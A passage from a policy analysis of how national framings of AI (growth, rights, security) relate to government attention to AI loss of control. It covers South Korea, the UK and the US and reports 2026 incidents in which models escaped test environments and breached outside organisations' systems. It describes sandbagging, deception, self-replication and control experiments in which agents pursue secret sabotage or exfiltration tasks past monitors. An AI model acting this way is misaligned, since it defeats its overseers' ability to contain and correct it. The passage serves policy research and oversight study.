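| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
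| Permission limits and deployment control | About one-fifth |

The last of these is the most relevant, and its test is strict. To get an A, a country must have arrangements for suspending, withdrawing, rolling back or taking over an AI system, and its authorities must have begun to suspend, withdraw or restrict one since 2024. One-fifth of 24 is about five countries.

However, the study counts decisions by data-protection, consumer and competition authorities as regulatory action, so a government that blocked a chatbot for mishandling personal data could get the same credit as one that stopped a model from copying itself. None of the 130 questions mentions loss of control. The study also excludes military AI, so it may miss much of the planning by governments with a security framing. A "no" answer means only that the group found no public evidence.

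The World Internet Conference presents its results indicator by indicator, without overall country scores or rankings, which is the main drawback for a test of framing. It also credits France, Germany and Italy with EU regulations that apply directly there, so all three would get similar marks on questions about AI law, whatever their own strategies emphasise.

### South Korea and what safety institutes are for

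A simpler measure of attention is whether a country has an AI safety institute, but this treats all institutes as equal even though they do different jobs. Uuk and colleagues contrast South Korea's institute, whose mandate includes loss of control, with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which focuses on weapons and cyber risks.

The Korean institute opened near Seoul in November 2024. The Korea Times (2024) listed abuse and loss of control among the risks it would research. In Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, the institute's first director gave autonomous replication, AI weapon systems and superintelligence as examples of loss of control. By the summer of 2025 the institute was working with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, on a map of AI risks. IST connects the project to growing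 concern about "diminishing human control of autonomous systems".

The case for the institute was nevertheless largely economic. Kim told The Korea Times that it would support Korean AI companies by reducing risks that might hold back their global competitiveness. Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* describes the institute as both evaluating risks and helping companies compete and expand abroad. South Korea thus funded work on loss of control while presenting it as good for business, as the argument about trust and adoption predicts.

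The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act afterwards, on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Article 12 lets the science minister run a safety institute to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks and to preserve trust in a society that uses AI. Slides by Korea AISI (2025) reproduce the article's list of the institute's tasks, which includes defining and analysing risks, studying how to evaluate AI systems, working on standards and cooperating with other countries. Loss of control is not on the list, so the institute's interest in it comes from its own reading of a broad mandate, and a director could drop it without breaking the law.

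Article 32 of the Act also requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues that computing power is a poor guide to risk. It recommends that the institute instead test AI systems after companies deploy them and publish the results. That would help with failures that show up in use, but it would come too late for a model that evaded its developer's control before release.

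According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the government had also not done enough in 2025 to set up the rules and bodies the Act needed.

South Korea scores 3 on the attention scale because the state funds an institute that researches loss of control. A more generous reader might give it a 4 for the duty in Article 32, but that duty covers risks in general, whereas the European Commission has named loss of control as a risk that companies must assess.

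Mandates can also change. In *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025), Kim said that the world's safety institutes were turning from theoretical threats posed by foundation models to malicious uses of AI. An institute could keep its budget and still be included in every count while paying less attention to loss of control. A narrow mandate can still allow useful work. The World Internet Conference notes that the US centre has started an initiative on standards for AI agents. Such standards could include ways to limit what agents may do.

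### How much attention does the evidence justify?

Low scores look like failures only if loss of control deserves more attention than it gets. In the most careful recent judgement, Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence "weakly plausible". They were grading the quality and direction of the evidence, so the phrase does not mean that loss of control is improbable.

The researchers examined what 19 recent experimental studies showed about eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Three of the researchers separately rated each study on whether it really measured the property, whether it covered the property's full range, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled differences by majority vote.

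| Property | Rating by Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible, with the broadest evidence |
| Reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Weakly plausible |
| Agency, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, persuasion, self-preservation | Weakly plausible, from few or narrow experiments |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative, because two studies conflict |
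| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible |

The rating for situational awareness depends heavily on the raters. Stricter scoring would lower it to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could raise it to "weakly plausible". The main difficulty is telling whether a model knows something about itself or has only memorised the right answer.

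None of the 19 studies gave strong evidence that its results would hold in real use. More funding would help, but Uuk and colleagues think no responsible experiment could ever provide such evidence for the most dangerous properties. It would be irresponsible, for example, to release a model onto the internet to see whether it can survive there. A government that waits for strong evidence of this kind may not get it until an accident happens.

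The rating may be too high or too low. The researchers chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more notice than null ones, so the sample probably makes the danger look better supported than it is. Two of the researchers also work for a campaigning organisation, the Future of Life Institute. But the AI systems in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, and their successors are much more capable. The study also leaves out passive loss of control, such as officials approving whatever the software drafts, so it can't show how much attention governments should give it.

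Expert opinion is more alarming than the experiments. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that the 272 experts, from 37 countries, gave 18 of the 24 risk categories more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes if current trends continue. This is some reason to take AI risk seriously, but it gives a government little help in setting priorities because three-quarters of the categories exceed that 10% threshold.

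The evidence best supports funding better tests, which corresponds to level 3. Uuk and colleagues recommend more realistic evaluations, monitoring after release and independent testers, and they trust tests of how a model behaves more than tests that ask it about itself. Some of this work also helps against misuse, since persuasion and self-replication would be useful to criminals. A binding duty to test, at level 4, is harder to justify by evidence of danger alone, but it can produce evidence that governments would not otherwise see. For a small state with no frontier developer, it may be sensible to take part in someone else's testing rather than run its own laboratory, and the scale would understate the attention this represents.

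### Safety institutes and strategy clusters

With these cautions, a rough comparison is possible. The international network of AI safety institutes provides a list of governments that have made some institutional commitment. Antoine and Chalmers' four clusters, built by scoring strategy texts on eight themes, provide an independent classification of those governments' strategies.

The network had ten members in October 2025, according to Yoo. Korea AISI's slides list them as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The clusters group only countries, which excludes the EU, and Antoine and Chalmers do not mention Kenya in their article. The other eight members all appear in named clusters.

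Calculating rates also requires the size of each cluster. Antoine and Chalmers sorted 56 countries into four clusters. They appear to list the two smaller clusters in full, with nine countries and five, which would leave 42 for the other two. They name 14 countries in the growth-oriented cluster and describe the ethics and regulation cluster as the largest, so the growth-oriented cluster should have between 14 and 20 members, and the ethics and regulation cluster between 22 and 28.

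| Cluster | Countries | Members of the network | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (ethics and regulation) | 22–28 | Canada, France, South Korea | 11–14% |
| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | 14–20 | Australia, UK, US | 15–21% |
| Balanced (economic and public) | 9 | Japan, Singapore | 22% |
| Low-salience (ethics and regulation) | 5 | None | 0% |

If a focus on rights led to engagement, the ethics and regulation cluster should have the highest rate, since it is the closest of the four to a rights framing. Its rate is lower than in both clusters that stress economic aims, but the differences are tiny in absolute terms. If the cluster has 25 countries, the middle of the possible range, three of them belong to the network, compared with five of the other 31. The true rate in the cluster could then plausibly be between 22 percentage points lower and 16 points higher than elsewhere. Fisher's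 exact test gives a p-value of 0.72 at this size and at least 0.70 at every possible size.

The clusters' ranking by rate could change depending on which one Kenya belongs to. If it belonged to the ethics and regulation cluster, that cluster's rate would rise to between 14% and 18%. If it belonged to the growth-oriented cluster, that cluster's rate would be the highest or nearly the highest.

Membership is also a poor measure of concern. Political ties to the United Kingdom and the United States explain much of who joined, and the network leaves out governments with similar bodies. India has a safety institute, and China has state-backed laboratories that study loss of control. Counting both would raise the economic and public cluster from two of nine countries to four (44%). A fair correction would also require searching the other 47 countries for similar bodies, but this example shows how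 easily the result could change.

Some countries' strategies are also too recent to have caused their commitments. The American strategy in the clusters dates from 2025, but the United States helped set up the network, which already existed in November 2024, when South Korea was preparing to join. Canada has since replaced its strategy. If the new one moved Canada to the growth-oriented cluster, the ethics and regulation cluster would have only two network members left.

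Because the themes leave out national security, the comparison cannot test the security view at all.

#### The attention scores so far

The attention scale measures the right thing, but for far fewer governments. Grouping the scores by the framings used so far gives this:

| Framing | Governments and attention levels |
|---|---|
| Rights-centred | EU 4 |
| Security-centred | China 3 |
| Growth-centred | UK 3, India 2, Singapore 2, Japan 1, most of the 13 African countries 0 |
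| Disputed | South Korea 3 |

The table is weaker evidence than it first appears that rights and security framings increase attention to loss of control and that growth framing reduces it. The growth-centred group has by far the lowest scores, but its low average comes mainly from African countries with small budgets and no frontier developers. The EU, the only rights-centred government, has the highest score, but a single case gives no meaningful average, and the EU's duty on frontier developers is based largely on product-safety law. The United Kingdom and China have the same score.

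South Korea's classification would depend on the coder. Antoine and Chalmers put its strategy in the ethics and regulation cluster, which is roughly the rights-centred group, and this would give that group a second high score. Someone who coded the government's explanation of its safety institute would classify South Korea as growth-centred, which would narrow the gap between the groups.

The same coders assigned both the framing and the attention level, which a sound codebook would also forbid. A coder who expects a security-minded government to take loss of control seriously may score it generously, for example by counting the Shanghai laboratory's work as the government's own. Counting that work is the only reason China scores above India and Singapore.

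Better data on readiness would be of limited help because there are few countries to compare. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, 17 appear by name in one of Antoine and Chalmers' clusters. Six are in the ethics and regulation cluster (Canada, France, Germany, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and South Korea) and six are in the growth-oriented cluster (Australia, Brazil, Ethiopia, Italy, the UK and the US). With six countries in each, a difference in how many have stable arrangements would be statistically significant only if it were at least as lopsided as five to none or six to one.

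### How large would the effect have to be?

A study that finds no link between framing and attention may be too small to detect one. A study's power is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false positive when there is no difference.

The largest sample that anyone has coded with categories for both rights and security is Faveri and Bhasin's 74 strategies. Of these, 23 include human rights as a goal. Suppose that all 23 are rights-centred, which is generous, and that 10% of the other 51 governments do something substantial about loss of control. The smallest rate among the 23 that a study could reliably distinguish from 10% follows from a standard approximation:

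2·arcsin(√p₁) − 2·arcsin(√p₀) = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here p₀ is the 10% rate in the comparison group, p₁ is the unknown rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 80% power. With groups of 23 and 51, the right-hand side is about 0.70, so p₁ is 39%. Under Fisher's exact test, which doesn't use this approximation, p₁ would have to be about 40%.

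A study of this size could be expected to detect an effect only if framing almost quadrupled the rate of attention to loss of control. That would mean about nine of the 23 rights-centred governments being attentive, compared with about five of the 51 others.

Smaller groups make matters worse:

| Group compared with all the other strategies | Sizes | Smallest detectable rate, against 10% |
|---|---|---|
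| Human rights as a goal | 23 and 51 | 39% |
| National security as a goal | 15 and 59 | 44% |
| An invented case: only 10 strategies truly centred on rights | 10 and 64 | 51% |

The invented case may be the most realistic, because a strategy can list human rights as a goal and still be mainly about growth.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on two assumptions. The first is that coders classify every strategy correctly, but random mistakes would shrink the measured gap. The second is that each government decides independently, but EU members share the AI Act and African Union members share a continental strategy, so the 74 strategies contain less information than 74 unrelated ones would. A researcher who counted every EU member as attentive because of the Act could find a strong correlation that depended on one law.

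Smaller effects would still matter. If a rights framing doubled the rate of attention from 10% to 20%, governments would have good reason to think about how they frame their strategies. But a study of 74 strategies would have only about a 20% chance of detecting that difference. Raising that chance to 80%, with the same proportion of rights-centred strategies, would take about 455 countries, more than twice the 205 states that Faveri and Bhasin searched.

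## What happened when the United Kingdom and the United States changed framing

A cross-country study has too few countries to detect a modest effect of framing. Following one government through a change of framing avoids part of this problem. The United Kingdom has kept the same language, legal tradition and alliances throughout, and DeepMind was based in London well before the country's first AI strategy. The United States has long been home to most of the leading developers. These facts cannot explain why either government paid more attention to loss of control in one year than in another.

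AI capability and, often, the party in power still vary. AI became more capable between any two dates considered here, which probably increased attention to loss of control. If attention stays level after a change of framing, the new framing may have had no effect, or it may have roughly offset the effect of progress in AI. If attention falls, something must have outweighed that effect.

The effect of a new government is easier to rule out in Britain than in the United States. Labour renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute seven months after taking office, so the same party governed just before and after the change. In the United States, the framing changed when a new president took office.

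The two cases are also not independent. Quinn, a journalist at the technology news site DIGIT, says the British government mirrored an earlier shift in America. Mark and Morison describe a wider change of mood after an "AI backlash" that lasted into the early 2020s, with falling investment and calls for a pause in development. Then private investment reached a record $252 billion in 2024, and the share of surveyed organisations using AI rose from 55% to 78% in a year. Both governments rewrote their AI policy soon afterwards, so the same optimism may have influenced both.

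### The United Kingdom from 2021 to 2023

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) centred on growth. Ministers wanted Britain to gain more economic growth from AI than any other country and to have the world's "most pro-innovation regulatory environment". Near the end, however, they wrote that the government takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. They said that concern about such systems reached well beyond the fringes of the field, although their own "first focus" was on AI that already existed.

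Two of the ten actions on governing AI followed from this. The Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks, and officials would work with defence, national security and leading researchers to prevent catastrophic ones. The strategy scores 1 on the attention scale. A generous reader might give it a 2 because it made the Office for AI responsible for assessing long-term risk, but ministers wrote about alignment and did not describe people losing the ability to stop a system. Even a 1 is notable for September 2021, 14 months before ChatGPT, because it shows that a growth-centred government could notice the problem early. An early publication date therefore doesn't fully excuse a strategy for omitting the problem.

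In April 2023, ministers announced £100 million for an expert taskforce. A government statement from that September, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), which republishes parliamentary records, still describes the taskforce's original purpose as helping the UK adopt the next generation of AI. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute took over the safety research, while the technology department kept the work on using AI in public services and strengthening British AI capabilities.

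Loss of control was one of the institute's four testing priorities, along with dangerous uses of AI, its effects on society, and the security of AI systems. Researchers would examine whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself, or adapt when people tried to intervene. The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, used more guarded language and called humanity losing control completely the "most unlikely but extreme risk". Britain had still moved to level 3, because the state was now paying for the work. The institute had no regulatory powers and would not certify models as safe or decide whether companies could release them.

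In 2023 the United Kingdom began to frame AI in terms of safety and gave more attention to loss of control, but the order of events does not suggest that one caused the other. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment for humanity". The government then set aside money for a taskforce, partly to encourage adoption of AI, and began to talk about safety as concern grew. This fits the view that framing is a by-product of concern.

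The UK is best described as having added a safety framing for frontier AI while keeping a growth framing for everything else. Its 2021 strategy stayed in place, and the government argued that safer AI would lead more people to adopt it. Under the definitions used here, an emphasis on safety counts as rights-centred, but many of the dangers ministers stressed in 2023, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, were closer to security concerns.

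### From "Safety" to "Security"

In January 2025 the Labour government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which was again about growth. *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a statement to Parliament by the technology secretary, describes the plan's aim as creating one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation. On 14 February, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

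The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* mentions weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not loss of control. In his statement to Parliament ten days later, however, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", as well as from people misusing them. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* quotes him as telling the Munich conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". A coder could therefore score the same minister differently depending on which February text they picked.

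Kyle was only partly right when he said that the institute's work would not change and had never centred on bias or free speech. The 2023 founding paper had included biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to test, and the press release now ruled out a focus on bias. The renaming therefore removed a concern about rights but kept the concern about loss of control.

Chauncey Starr's old distinction between two kinds of risk helps explain this. As Khlaaf and Myers West recount, he separated individual risk, the chance that a particular person will be harmed, from societal risk, the chance of an event that harms very many people at once. Starr thought that military organisations and autocracies gave too much weight to societal risk, while democracies considered a mixture of both. Bias in a hiring program is an individual risk, and severe loss of control is a societal one.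 A turn towards security can therefore weaken protection for individuals without reducing attention to loss of control.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) took the new partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence. The government described the partnership as a way to assess risks. The UK institute's publications since the renaming are not mainly about military uses, but it does not publish all of its work, so outsiders cannot fully settle the question.

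### The institute before and after

The institute's budgets before and after the renaming are difficult to compare. The original £100 million was a one-off investment in a taskforce with wider duties, followed by a promise of annual funding for the rest of the decade. The AI Security Institute now says its funding is £66 million per financial year, so the difference between the two figures does not represent a cut of a third.

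The institute's funding looks roughly stable for the next few years. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* gives it £240 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that this is part of £2 billion for carrying out the growth plan, so the institute's tests for loss of control are in effect funded from that plan. WiredGov's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) says the £2 billion covers 2026–27 to 2029–30. If the £240 million covers the same four years, the institute will get £60 million a year, about 9% less than now before inflation.

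The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff. *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of that year, and the institute's *Fourth progress report* reported over 30 in May. Much of this growth may have come before the institute changed its name in February 2025, so little of it can be credited to the new name, but the change evidently did not drive researchers away in large numbers.

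| | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | £100 million to start, then a promise of annual funding | £66 million a year |
| Technical staff | 23 in February 2024, over 30 in May 2024 | Over 100 |
| Models tested, in total | 16 by November 2024 | Over 30 by December 2025 |
| Place of loss of control | One of four testing priorities | Teams for autonomous systems, control and alignment |
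| Research grants | Included grants on systemic risks from AI | Also included over £27 million for alignment, partly from companies |

The figures for models tested come from two anniversary reviews, *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung) and *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). The figures measure overall testing activity rather than attention to loss of control, since many of the tests concern biology or hacking.

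The research is better evidence. *Our Research Agenda*, which the AI Security Institute published under its new name, describes one team that studies whether AI systems could escape restrictions, a second that develops ways to restrain them, and a third that looks for ways to make systems that don't try to cause harm. The first team has built 50 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. It also studies "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during a test, for instance by behaving well until it detects evidence that the testing period is over.

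The second team works on what happens inside AI companies, where a model may have access to the code and computers that run it. Its experiments work roughly as follows:

1. Researchers build a copy of the sort of software environment that a leading developer uses.
2. They give an AI agent a legitimate main task, such as an ordinary coding request.
3. They also give it a secret side task. It might have to smuggle out the files that make up a model, leak passwords, start an unauthorised copy of itself, or sabotage safety research.
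4. Monitors, which may be other AI models or people, try to catch it.
5. The researchers look at how often the agent succeeds unnoticed, then improve the safeguards and try again.

This method tests whether the safeguards would hold if the model misbehaved, so no one needs to know whether it would choose to. The institute hopes to build safety cases from such experiments. In one sketch, a company could argue that an agent won't leak sensitive data, provided that its testers have drawn out the agent's full abilities, the safeguards work as well in use as in tests, and the company extrapolates cautiously. The sketch meets Khlaaf and Myers West's demand for a specific setting, but not their demand for a limit on risk, because no public body has decided what likelihood of a leak is acceptable.

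The AI Security Institute has also begun to study passive loss of control. In 2025 it started work on "societal resilience", which includes tracking whether people rely too much on AI and whether essential services come to depend on it. In December it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which has a section on loss of control.

Its largest new commitment is the Alignment Project, a research fund launched in the summer of 2025. DIGIT reported grants of up to £1 million, plus computing power. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* invites proposals for stopping AI systems that attempt dangerous actions and for designing systems that would not attempt them. By February 2026 the fund had over £27 million and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

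The British state is providing at most about £21 million of this, because OpenAI gave £5.6 million and Microsoft, Anthropic and several charities are also supporters. The institute tests some of these companies' models, which creates a possible conflict of interest. Ministers justified the project largely as a way to increase AI adoption, because they see a lack of trust as one of the main barriers to it. They thus used a growth argument to support research on loss of control, as defenders of growth-centred policy had said was possible.

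None of this takes the UK beyond level 3. Beaumont mentions several exercises that helped officials prepare for crises, but does not say whether officials rehearsed a loss of control in any of them. If they did, the UK would reach level 4.

### The AI bill that did not arrive

Britain could also have reached level 4 through legislation. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to give the institute a basis in law.

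The UK's AI bill would have required companies to hand over their models for testing, but ministers kept postponing it because they feared a backlash from the new American administration, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reports that they later set this narrow bill aside for a broader one that would also cover copyright. No bill had appeared by March 2026, and the King's Speech that May did not include one, according to Jones's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (2026).

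The lack of a law has practical effects. In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the institute receives systematic information about incidents in critical infrastructure. In a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), pointed to close collaboration with developers and confirmed that the institute studies how AI might evade human control. He did not describe any channel through which a power company or a hospital would report an incident.

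The reported fear of Washington suggests that a change of framing in the United States may have held back binding rules in Britain, even though British ministers still worried about loss of control. Britain's own growth framing could also explain the bill's fate, since the weaker version of the crowding-out argument predicts that a government with this framing will pay for research but hesitate to impose duties. But Rishi Sunak's government, which spoke more about AI safety than any British government before or since, had also declined to rush into regulation.

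### The United States: a duty that lasted 15 months

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, covered civil rights, privacy, workers' interests and national security, so its framing combined rights and security. It is the clearest official American text on loss of control from that period. It set rules for "dual-use foundation models", meaning very capable general models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Two of its three examples of such a threat concern weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and the third is a model that permits the "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

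Companies training such models had to tell the government about their plans, security measures and safety test results, including the results of any tests for self-replication. Until officials set a different threshold, this applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's later threshold for presuming systemic risk. The United States narrowly reached level 4 because the duty to report was binding and explicitly covered loss of control. The order did not require companies to make a dangerous model safer, or even to run a particular test.

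The US AI Safety Institute was founded at the same time as its British counterpart, within the standards agency NIST, but was much smaller. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. It signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. In October, the president asked it in a national security memorandum to test, among other things, whether models could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously. The US framing was by then mostly about security, but it still covered part of the loss-of-control problem.

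President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, in what Quinn describes as one of his first official acts. An order three days later made it American policy to maintain "global AI dominance". The revocation ended the reporting duty at once, because the Commerce Department had not finished the permanent rule for regular reports that it proposed in September 2024. The American score fell from 4 to 2, a level based on the institute's remaining mandate.

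In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre was to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to look for weaknesses and hidden influence in rival countries' AI systems, and that autumn it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

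Critics of a security framing expect this narrower focus on adversaries. The word "demonstrable" also puts loss of control at the same disadvantage as India's preference for evidence of past harm does.

#### Control returns in the Action Plan

The American government published its national strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. It presents AI as a contest in which the United States should build quickly and remove regulations that stand in the way. But it also includes a section on interpretability (the study of why a model produces a particular output), control, and robustness (a model's resistance to manipulation).

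The White House acknowledged there that even experts often cannot explain what advanced models do, and that this makes them hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. It recommended a research programme led by DARPA, the US military's research agency, with the renamed centre as a partner. It also wanted the next federal research plan to prioritise these subjects.

This makes control a named research priority, so the score is 2. It would rise to 3 once the programme funded work on loss of control. The passage supports the view that security institutions give attention to the risk, because the White House gave a military reason for the research. That reason also limits what one can expect from the research, since an army wants predictable systems so that it can use them more, and greater dependence could add to passive loss of control.

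The White House recommended the research and faster military adoption at the same time, whereas Khlaaf and Myers West would require proof of safety before adoption.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national law on AI. They bear on loss of control mainly indirectly, by calling for federal law to override state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. California's Senate Bill 53, which places duties on frontier developers, could be one of those laws. If Congress agreed without creating an equivalent federal duty, Americans could lose the closest thing they had to a replacement for the 2023 order. The recommendations change nothing until Congress acts, so the federal score remains 2.

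### When did attention follow framing?

| Date | Change | Framing | Attention level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | | | |
| September 2021 | National AI Strategy | Growth | 1 |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute founded | Growth, with safety for frontier AI | 3 |
| January 2025 | AI Opportunities Action Plan | Growth | 3 |
| February 2025 | Institute renamed | Growth, with security for frontier AI | 3 |
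| March 2026 | Alignment Project under way, no AI bill | Growth, with security for frontier AI | 3 |
| **United States** | | | |
| October 2023 | Executive order | Rights and security | 4 |
| January 2025 | Order revoked | Growth and rivalry | 2 |
| June 2025 | Institute renamed | Growth and security | At most 2 |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Growth and rivalry | 2 |
| March 2026 | Legislative recommendations | Growth | 2 |

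The clearest case of attention to loss of control changing along with framing was in the United States in January 2025. Attention fell even though AI was becoming more capable. The new framing could explain the fall, but the change of president could explain it equally well. Trump had campaigned on revoking Biden's executive order on AI, and might have done so however his officials later talked about AI.

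In Britain, attention to loss of control did not measurably change on the scale after either change of framing in 2025. The detailed record suggests a modest increase, since the institute gained staff and a large research fund. The change of language may still have limited that increase, because the institute might have grown faster or received its legal powers under a government that talked mainly about safety.

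Britain's 2021 strategy and its 2025 plan both centre on growth, yet attention to loss of control rose from 1 to 3 between them, much as Japan's rose between two plans with the same goal. On a strict reading, the UK changed the framing of one institution twice but never changed its national framing. Britain is therefore good evidence that attention can rise under a growth framing, and weaker evidence about what happens when a whole strategy changes its framing.

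A delayed effect is harder to rule out. Only 13 months passed between the British renaming and March 2026, and institutions often continue with plans and contracts made before a change. The American Action Plan came six months after the revocation, and even there, officials who had stayed on might partly explain the recovery in attention.

### Do institutions outlast the words that created them?

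One explanation for Britain's record is that an institution with staff in place continues its work even if ministers rename it. Several of the institute's leaders stayed through the renaming, which supports this explanation. Ian Hogarth chaired the taskforce in 2023 and still chairs the institute. Jade Leung was its chief technology officer by May 2024 and still is. Geoffrey Irving, who arrived from Google DeepMind in early 2024 to direct research, is now chief scientist. The AI Security Institute gained a director from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, but most of the people who chose its research questions had been there before the renaming.

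The American institute also survived its renaming, which shows the limits of this explanation. It kept its place in NIST and continued to test models, but with a different mission. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. An organisation can therefore survive a change of framing but stop paying attention to loss of control. The British institute had far more money and many more specialists. Its work was also easier to preserve, because Kyle wanted to keep it, while the new American administration was hostile to much of what its predecessor had done.

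Inertia is a better explanation for a government continuing a programme than for starting a new one, and the Alignment Project began about five months after the renaming. Staff who already cared about the problem may have proposed it. Their tests also gave them new reasons for concern, since recent models had shown early signs of the abilities needed for sandbagging. Such an institute keeps giving evidence about the danger it was set up to study to ministers who might otherwise have lost interest.

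The language of safety in 2023 may have helped attract researchers who would not have joined a body for promoting adoption, and those researchers may then have sustained the work after the language changed. If so, the work persisted partly because of the earlier framing. A study that compared only current framing with current attention would miss this effect and attribute the attention to the institution alone.

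The American reporting duty had no such protection. It depended on an order that a president could cancel with a signature, and it ended before the regulation meant to support it was ready. This level 4 measure disappeared in a day, while a level 3 measure in Britain survived two changes of language and a change of government. The institute is protected partly by funding allocated until 2030, although a minister could still redirect its research without asking Parliament. According to Computer Weekly, a later reorganisation is to place it in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which would bring it closer to power but also make it more exposed to the next prime minister's priorities for AI.

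## How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

The British and American governments changed their framing while AI was also changing, so it is hard to tell what effect the new framing had. In 2026, however, governments with different framings learned of the same AI incidents within the same few weeks, so differences in timing can't explain why some did more than others. Many other factors still could. For example, the two main companies involved were American, and the EU's power to enforce its rules on frontier models happened to begin between the first disclosures and the first official measures.

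A rough indicator of adaptability combines how many days a government took to adopt its first new measure, where that measure sits on the attention scale, and whether the government extended its existing instruments to cover the new danger, relabeled them, or replaced them.

### What happened, and whether it was loss of control

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that only selected partners, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, would get its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the company warned that the model might enable cyberattacks unless software makers could first test it against their own defences.

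On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped a closed environment during an internal test of hacking ability and had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. This led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the runs, Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to the systems of a total of three outside organisations.

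Other cases became public later. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for AI agents.

Anthropic made its April decision because it was worried that people might misuse the model. Loss of control had little to do with it, and Anthropic kept the model under tight control. A government that responded only to Mythos might therefore have improved its cyber defences without considering loss of control.

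The July incidents are harder to classify. Both companies had told their models to break into systems, but only as part of an exercise, and nobody had chosen the real targets. The European Commission's definition of loss of control arguably covers a model that attacks a third party's systems while its developer believes it is contained. The stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. OpenAI deactivated the research prototype involved, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Stix and colleagues would probably classify these cases as Deviation, the mildest of their three degrees of loss of control.

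The companies also describe their incidents differently. OpenAI concluded that it needed to strengthen its models' alignment as well as its monitoring and containment. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had been told they had no internet access when they did. It found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. But in the four runs that affected one organisation, an older model recognised that the system was real and continued anyway. Anthropic's newest model stopped once it realised this, although the company warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

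Neither company is a neutral source. Fortune (2026) points out that when a company announces that its model hacked another firm unaided, it is also making "a subtle brag". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by The National (2026), compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container. He argued that people would demand accountability from such a company and would not "marvel at the engineering".

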